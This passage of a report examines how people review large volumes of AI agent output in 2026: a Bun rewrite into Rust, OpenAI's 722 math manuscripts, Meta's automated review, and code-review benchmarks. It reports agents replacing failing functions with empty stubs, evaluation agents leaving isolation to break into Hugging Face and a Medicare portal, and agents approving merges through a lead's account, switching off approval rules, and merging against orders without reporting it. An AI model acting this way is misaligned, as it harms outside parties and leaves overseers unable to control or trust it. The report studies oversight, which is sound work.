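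Feedback might correct that impression, but many reviewers receive none. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

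## Four cases of output or activity too large to read in full

In four cases from 2026, agents produced more output or activity than the people responsible for them could read in full. One engineer had agents translate a large program into another programming language in 11 days. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. About 700 of its agents joined an attack on another company. At a startup, agents approved code through the technical lead's account. Most of the reports on these cases come from people involved in the work, so they are better evidence of what people checked than of how well the checks worked.

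### Moving Bun to another language

Developers download Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains how he used agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash or use more and more memory. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

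The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and the finished pull request added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner ran about 50 workflows in which up to 64 copies of Claude at a time wrote code, looked for errors in it and corrected them. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read the added lines, roughly a working year. If Sumner had read day and night for all 11 days, he would have covered 13% of them.

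Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could check the new version as they had the old one. On Linux, the suite has about 60,600 tests containing 1.39 million checks. He merged the change only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were not being skipped.

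The tests were useful because people had written them before the agents started, using a working program as the standard. When Sumner gave the agents the easier target of getting the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. Empty functions compile, but they fail any test that needs them to do something.

Sumner put much of his own effort into instructions that affected every file. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, which Claude wrote up as a guide. He read through the guide and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the run he read samples of the output, and when he found a recurring problem he changed the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand.

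Before merging, he checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. He also read "a lot of the code" with the old and new versions side by side, but doesn't say how many lines.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the code inside it in every version of a program, while Rust's "debug_assert!" removes that code from the version that users receive. In one place, that code also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. The close match between the old and new code made the new code easy to review but also hid this kind of error.

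Another error was easier to spot. An agent had set a storage limit to 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment saying 64 was a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran out of room. The tests evidently didn't use enough files to reach the limit, but someone searching the code for unfinished work might have found the comment.

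After the merge on 14 May, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to the software and checks for failures. By July, the fuzzer had run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times. This led to about 15 pull requests, so people reviewed only the cases where something had gone wrong.

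Users started to depend on the code before its official release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has included the new version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. He noted on 19 July that Bun had not yet released this version outside its test channel.

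Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that barely anyone otherwise noticed the change. Use on that scale is a serious test, but it mostly reveals errors that people can see, so the 19 failures are a minimum. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly. The tests also can't reveal old errors that they never covered, and the agents copied at least one of those into the new version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used.

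### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the collection therefore doesn't necessarily solve 722 separate problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Each published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, whereas a specialist can spend weeks checking one difficult paper.

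For many of the results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. A reader can skip the steps of a proof that Lean accepts, but still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean can't check whether they match the claim in the paper. Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. For example, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so the claim that a − b is never negative is true there but false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement can also be true only because it is about objects that don't exist. The reader should also check that the proof makes no additional assumptions, which is quick because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

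A formal proof may also differ from the argument in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

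The mismatch matters even if the theorem is true. Mathematicians had been trying to follow the paper partly because the Lean proof suggested it was worth the effort. But the computer had checked a different argument, so the paper's own argument might still contain a mistake.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Specialists who read the document over the following days said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had announced that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

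By late November, about 42% of the main October results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 still had none. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to correct a proof or a claim.

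Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. If the audit did find it, OpenAI could have caught it before publishing by waiting one more day.

Mathematicians have found it hard even to decide what to read. OpenAI's guide to the manuscripts is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through the list of abstracts overwhelming. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the work.

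Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

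These reactions come from experts who chose what to read, so they can't give an error rate for the collection. The three withdrawals out of 722 count only errors that somebody found and couldn't repair. A random sample would give a better estimate. If specialists thoroughly checked 30 randomly chosen results that lack formal proofs and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of such results were wrong. That would still take months of expert time, and it wouldn't show which of the unchecked results to trust.

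OpenAI handled its next results differently. On 26 October, it claimed to have disproved a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published both the text and a Lean proof, and that three specialists, two of whom proposed the assumption in 1999, will examine the disproof. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof in physics but kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects other researchers from wasting time on a bad proof, but it also means they can't help check it.

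### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

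Reading the messages and files at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours, which is full-time work for five or six people from 20 July to 26 August. Many files would take much longer than a minute. A record of this size needs the kind of automated filtering that METR uses in its time-horizon evaluations.

Some of the conclusions depend more on close reading than others. A program can count the messages and list the agents that posted them, but finding out why the agents attacked requires interpreting what they wrote. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That judgement covers hundreds of agents, and a few misleading or unread messages could affect it more than they would affect the count of participants.

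In another case, OpenAI took much longer to find out. On 18 June, its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The company didn't learn this until August, at least six weeks later. If a review begins only after someone notices a problem, the delay before it matters much more than its speed.

The engineer with the billing migration knows she has a pull request to check, but unauthorised access doesn't come with one, so a company needs some other reason to look for it.

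### Who approved the code at a startup

The other three cases involve very large outputs, but small pull requests can also add up to too much reading. Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the 786 pull requests that Bashi AI's three-person engineering team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the team's technical lead, linked 657 of them (84%) to agents, either because the agents had left marks or because the pull requests came from his account, which his agents used.

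The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its software, the team required each change to pass automated tests and receive approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October to the end of the study, all 263 merges into the main code met this rule, not counting routine updates by an automated service.

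| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with marks of an agent's work | 57 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such marks | 14 |

In 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. An agent had also worked on the change in 57 of those merges. The auditor would see two people checking each other's work, although one agent might have written the code and another approved it.

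Manji had decided on some of the 71 approvals himself and told an agent to submit them, and he had left others to agents he had told to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which were which, so an approval alone doesn't show whether a person made the decision. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes were in the product customers use.

The engineers' approvals are also hard to interpret. One engineer told Manji that AI agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then reads the agents' findings, decides what to post, and usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The other engineer gave a higher rating for reading and understanding every line. Manji manages both engineers, which may have affected their answers.

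On 14 October, one engineer approved eight connected pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Together, the pull requests changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. Reviewing them all in ten minutes would mean reading almost 8,000 lines an hour, but the approval times don't show whether the engineer had read the changes earlier in the day.

This is a problem for studies that treat written comments as a sign of human attention. If some developers at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also used agents to draft comments or submit approvals, the company's records may overstate how much people reviewed. Bashi AI is one very small team, and nobody knows how common this practice is elsewhere.

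The records do show which account approved which version of the code, when, and whether the tests had passed before the merge. Manji wrote a program to check this for every merge, and it found cases where the rule hadn't worked. On 1 October, a script recorded four merges as passing their tests when they hadn't. In late September and early October, agents using Manji's account also switched off the approval rule around individual merges, mostly during emergency security work. Once, the rule was off for ten seconds. Of the 17 merges that broke the rule that week, 13 were approved afterwards and four never were.

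Agents' own reports were not a reliable way to find such problems. In August, Manji told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, and he learned of them from a routine query.

The engineers did catch errors that the automated tests missed. In one pull request, a test had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer. Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they checked a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or extreme values. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which people who only reran the supplied example usually missed the defect.

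A useful review may not affect what the team merges. On 16 October, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure first. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as full approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. The engineer could have prevented this by requesting changes instead.

The median time from opening to merging rose from 1 hour before 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, to 21.7 hours afterwards. But the team also changed its tests and cleared a backlog in those weeks, so the increase doesn't show how much time review added. Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals, though he hadn't yet tried this. Even then, an approval wouldn't show how much of the change the person had read.

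### Cheap checks and late discoveries

Bun's developers had spent years writing tests, so an easy check existed before the agents started work. For the mathematical results, OpenAI could produce a formal proof of some main results, but specialists have to read the rest. At Bashi AI, tests could check what the code did, but there was no way to check who had decided to approve it. OpenAI evidently had no check that identified the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

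Checks like Bun's take work beforehand. But if a team wants an agent to rewrite an old billing system that lacks good tests, writing tests first might still save more review time than reading the new code more carefully.

The value of finding an error late also varied. Bun's team fixed the 19 known failures, although some users had already run into them. OpenAI withdrew three papers, though their readers had probably lost some time already. But stopping the agents after the attack on Hugging Face couldn't undo the break-in.

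At Bashi AI, the team can still reverse a bad change, but it can no longer tell who approved many of its changes. Claude Code deletes its traces after about 30 days, and the surviving ones don't show whether Manji or an agent made the decision. Recording this at the time would have taken a few seconds.

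## Trials of AI reviewers and of sorting changes by risk

A team can reduce the human attention spent per line by having a model read a change first and point the reviewer to likely problems, or by using a rule to pick out changes that nobody needs to read. Meta has described a system that does both, and several research teams have measured how many bugs AI reviewers find and how people behave when using them.

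### How Meta picks changes that nobody reads

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's reviewers were falling behind. Within a year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both increases apply to the same code, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. The researchers attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

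Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which reviews some changes and merges them without a person. Many of these changes come from RACER, an AI coding tool that works from preset prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A RACER change goes through five steps:

1. RADAR checks the runbook's record. Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live product), and people must rarely have reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit.
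2. Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code, including open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. A change from a trusted runbook passes if it is among the safest 50%. Changes from other AI sources must be among the safest 20%.
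4. A language model reads the code and looks for safe kinds of edit, such as documentation or added tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. It approves the change only if it finds no warning signs and rates its own confidence at 8 or more out of 10.
5. RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. The rules are stricter for changes that people write, and by default only the safest 5% of these qualify. Authors can merge qualifying changes immediately and have a colleague review them later, and RADAR waives the later review if a change meets further criteria. When a program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, a person approves the edit once, and the resulting changes skip the risk score and the language model.

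Each part of the company can set its own thresholds. One part has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model instead.

The billing migration would almost certainly go to a human reviewer, because it is complex and changes how customers pay. RADAR could help the engineer only by taking smaller changes out of her queue.

### What the incident rates show

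RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so those figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. In the researchers' example, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 changes cause incidents. Six would be among the 100 flagged changes and four among the other 900, so the flagged group would have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if every change had received the same review. Much of the fiftyfold gap could come from selection.

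A fair test would take changes that RADAR was ready to approve and send a random half of them to human reviewers. Meta didn't assign changes randomly, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude. Their rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge.

The low incident rate is still good evidence that RADAR mostly picks harmless changes. That matters more to Meta than whether a person would have done better, since the aim is to find changes that don't need human review. The researchers report that experts examined every incident and judged that none had "been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that ordinary review would have missed them too.

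The evidence about how far a company can loosen the rules is weaker. Meta raised one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The researchers conclude that safety didn't suffer, but they give incident and revert rates only for the whole period, so people outside Meta can't tell whether the looser threshold affected safety. They also don't report the approval rate under the old threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much it increased.

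They also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time. The median time a change spent waiting for review and being reviewed fell by 35%. Simple changes would probably have been quicker anyway, and neither figure measures the hours reviewers saved. Some of the changes might also not exist without automation. RACER alone was merging about 3,000 a week, and if nobody would have done that tidying by hand, approving it automatically doesn't free anyone's time.

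Houck, who writes for DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, is impressed by RADAR but warns that teams could lose some of the knowledge they gain from human review. In his own research, developers wanted AI to flag risky changes and handle routine checks, but not to merge code or take final responsibility.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Some developers talk of a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested whether AI reviewers are good enough for that. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, consists of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the cases and missed it in the other half.

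The AI reviewer received the code and the pull request's description, but no hint that there was a bug. It listed its comments in order of severity, and three language models judged whether any of the first five described the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of these judgements by hand and agreed with almost all. They also examined 40 of the bugs and considered 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

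| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught | Found, of bugs that people missed | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Averaged over both halves, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Opus 5, released in July. But Opus 5 writes nearly three times as many comments. If a person reads only the first comment, the rate rises from 36% to 42%, so much of the improvement depends on someone reading more comments.

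Bugs in larger changes are harder for AI reviewers to find, and probably for people too. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection fell by 41% for each increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a 50% chance of detection would fall to about 37%. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The median change in the benchmark was only 189 lines, so the results are weak evidence about a change of 2,400 lines.

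The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required knowledge of other code or a test run. In 95.6% of runs by the six largest models, the agents opened the file with the bug, but they commented on that file in only 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. Running code accounted for only about 8% of the agents' steps.

The researchers also built 800 tasks from two internal repositories at a large company, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap in detection. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, during training. A company using an AI reviewer on its own internal code should therefore expect a lower detection rate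 than the one reported for open-source projects.

### False alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Each task has one known bug, and nobody checked whether an agent's other comments were correct. An agent that wrote five plausible but wrong comments along with the right one would get full marks.

Suppose a team has 100 pull requests, ten of which contain a serious bug. An AI reviewer finds seven of those bugs and writes six comments on every pull request. If judging each comment takes two minutes, the team spends 20 hours on all 600, or nearly three hours for each serious bug found. Some of the other comments may be useful, but the benchmark can't show how many.

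*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that this problem gets worse when developers design an agent to find every hidden issue. Such agents also raise many spurious issues, so a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily save time.

Detection rates also vary widely between benchmarks. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a larger test by the same team (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight review agents found only about a third of known defects. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Those defects come from problems reported after the code was in use, so the fairest comparison is with the bugs that human reviewers missed in CRBugBench, where detection rates ranged from 23% to 64%. The two teams used different agents and bugs, and either could explain the gap.

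### The case for AI reviewers

Many of the bugs in CRBugBench reached the main code because people missed them. Finding 64% of those at about $3 and ten minutes each is useful, even if sorting through the comments takes some time.

AI reviewers can also do tedious checks that a busy colleague would probably skip. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on some of them. It found that the code worked on only two of nine livestream pages. In another project, it installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program. Other models missed both bugs.

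In Yang and colleagues' analysis, human reviewers were relatively better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, and agents at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI review through GitHub Copilot. They ran the models in Copilot's command-line tool and report that the tool did better than Anthropic's Claude Code. But they also conclude that agents aren't ready to replace people on important changes, which doesn't serve Microsoft's interest in selling automation.

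Results in companies are more mixed. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

### When a person starts from an AI's review

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the half that people caught to the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that Opus 5 caught. The calculation assumes that people who have seen the AI's comments would still find everything they would have found alone.

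An older experiment suggests that they might not. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with professional experience to review programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted defects in the programs, most of which made the code harder to maintain, while some were bugs. They collected 24 reviews in each of three conditions. Developers worked alone in the first, started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4) in the second, and started from a list of every planted defect in the third. The researchers had written that list but presented it as an AI review.

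| Measure | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues but found no more of the seeded defects. Two outside developers rated the severity of ChatGPT's additional issues at 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the seeded defects. ChatGPT also missed some serious defects, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

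The developers seem to have looked mainly where ChatGPT pointed. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the seeded defects on average, and developers working alone found about half. If ChatGPT and the developers had missed defects independently, together they should have found about 71%, but developers given ChatGPT's reviews still found only half. Those developers also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 in total compared with 484 for developers working alone.

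Neither kind of AI review saved time. Developers took longer on average with both, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Even a perfect list of comments didn't save time, probably because the developers had to understand and check each one and couldn't know that the list was complete.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes this result as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. That is too strong, since the developers found as many seeded defects as before. The experiment was also small, and today's models find far more than GPT-4 did. As the third condition shows, a better model would raise the detection rate even if reviewers added nothing to its list. But reviewers would then do little more than confirm the model's comments,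 and any bugs it missed would get through.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. This would keep the two reviews more independent, but the person would spend at least as much time as before.

### Workload and speed in open-source projects

GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who didn't, using the staggered difference-in-differences method described earlier. After adoption, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

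For the typical maintainer in the data, who reviewed only one or two pull requests a month, the 10% increase is roughly one more every four months. The calculation adds one to each count before taking logarithms, so the 10% applies to the count plus one. The comment count may include Copilot's own comments, although maintainers would still have to read those. People might also turn on an AI reviewer because their project is getting busier, in which case some of the extra work would have come anyway.

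Contributors changed their behaviour too. The number of human-written pull requests jumped in the first month, then fell below that of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. People also added about 14% fewer lines per pull request.

Human-written pull requests merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but pull requests from automated accounts merged more slowly. The second result is weak evidence about AI agents, because they wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests and most of the automated accounts follow simple rules, for example to update a project's dependencies.

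Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, from before the projects used AI reviewers until after they had adopted AI agents as reviewers. Decisions came faster in the agent period in projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, but speed didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers from early on.

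| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per thousand changed lines, before AI | Change in the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Early reliance on simpler AI reviewers | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Quick move to AI agents | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

The researchers divide the time to a decision by the size of the change, so a pull request that doubles in length and waits just as long counts as decided twice as fast. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. Some of the gain still seems real, because in the same two groups of projects, reviews that agents started were also less likely to take more than two days.

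Quality didn't clearly improve, but the study provides little evidence about it because Zhong and colleagues counted warning signs in the review process, such as changes of over 500 lines or pull requests without a useful description, rather than defects. Most kinds of review involving AI had more of these signs than human-only review, mainly because they counted it as a warning sign if the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews everything will automatically trigger this warning, whether or not it reviews well.

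Their description of how people respond to agents is more useful. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The same reasoning led people to accept wrong answers in the Magentic-UI experiments.

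### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make the same mistake in both roles. For example, an agent that lacks information about an unusual type of contract will write code that ignores it, and a reviewer that lacks the same information will miss the omission. The problem may be worse if the author agent checks its work before submitting it, because it will fix the bugs it can detect and leave those the model is worst at detecting. A reviewer that catches 64% of ordinary bugs might catch far fewer of these.

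Yang and colleagues ran a test related to an obvious remedy, which is to use a different model as the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs on its own. An agent that combined three separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 60.8%, and one that combined reviews by three different models found 59.8% at about the same cost. The mixed group should have done better if the models missed very different bugs. However, its final lists were shorter, so the combining agent may have discarded correct comments that only one model had made.

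The test doesn't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code, because it compared reviewers rather than pairs of author and reviewer. To find out, researchers would need to have several models write code, collect the bugs that survive, and see whether each model misses more of its own bugs than of the others'.

AI reviewers can also miss the same mistakes as the author because they trust the author's description. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should, but every model approved it. In another case, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Agents write a confident description for nearly everything they submit, so this weakness could matter more for their code than for people's. Test suites and proofs like those used for Bun and OpenAI's mathematics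 don't depend on the description.

### When the risk score is wrong

In Adams and colleagues' example, a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the dangerous ones leaves the other 40% among the unflagged changes. RADAR reduces this danger by approving only changes well below that cut-off and adding other checks. But the researchers don't report how many incidents came from the safest half of changes, which is what someone setting a threshold of 50% would most want to know.

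A ranking also can't show whether changes are getting riskier overall, because half of them are always in the safest half. If agents began to write worse code and Meta kept updating the ranking, the same share would still pass this step. The check on each runbook's record might catch the decline, but only after some incidents or reverts.

The score can reflect only harm that somebody noticed. It mainly predicts production incidents, so a silent defect might never count as a mistake, and the code containing it could look safer the longer nobody complains.

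Meta monitors incidents and reverts and can pause a source of changes that causes trouble, which limits the damage from visible failures. To look for silent defects, it could send a random 1% of the changes RADAR merged to experienced reviewers without telling them RADAR had approved the changes. Of the 331,720 merged so far, about 3,300 would be reviewed, taking 550 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers who can recognise serious defects found none, the rate of such defects would very likely be below one in a thousand, by the sampling calculation described earlier.
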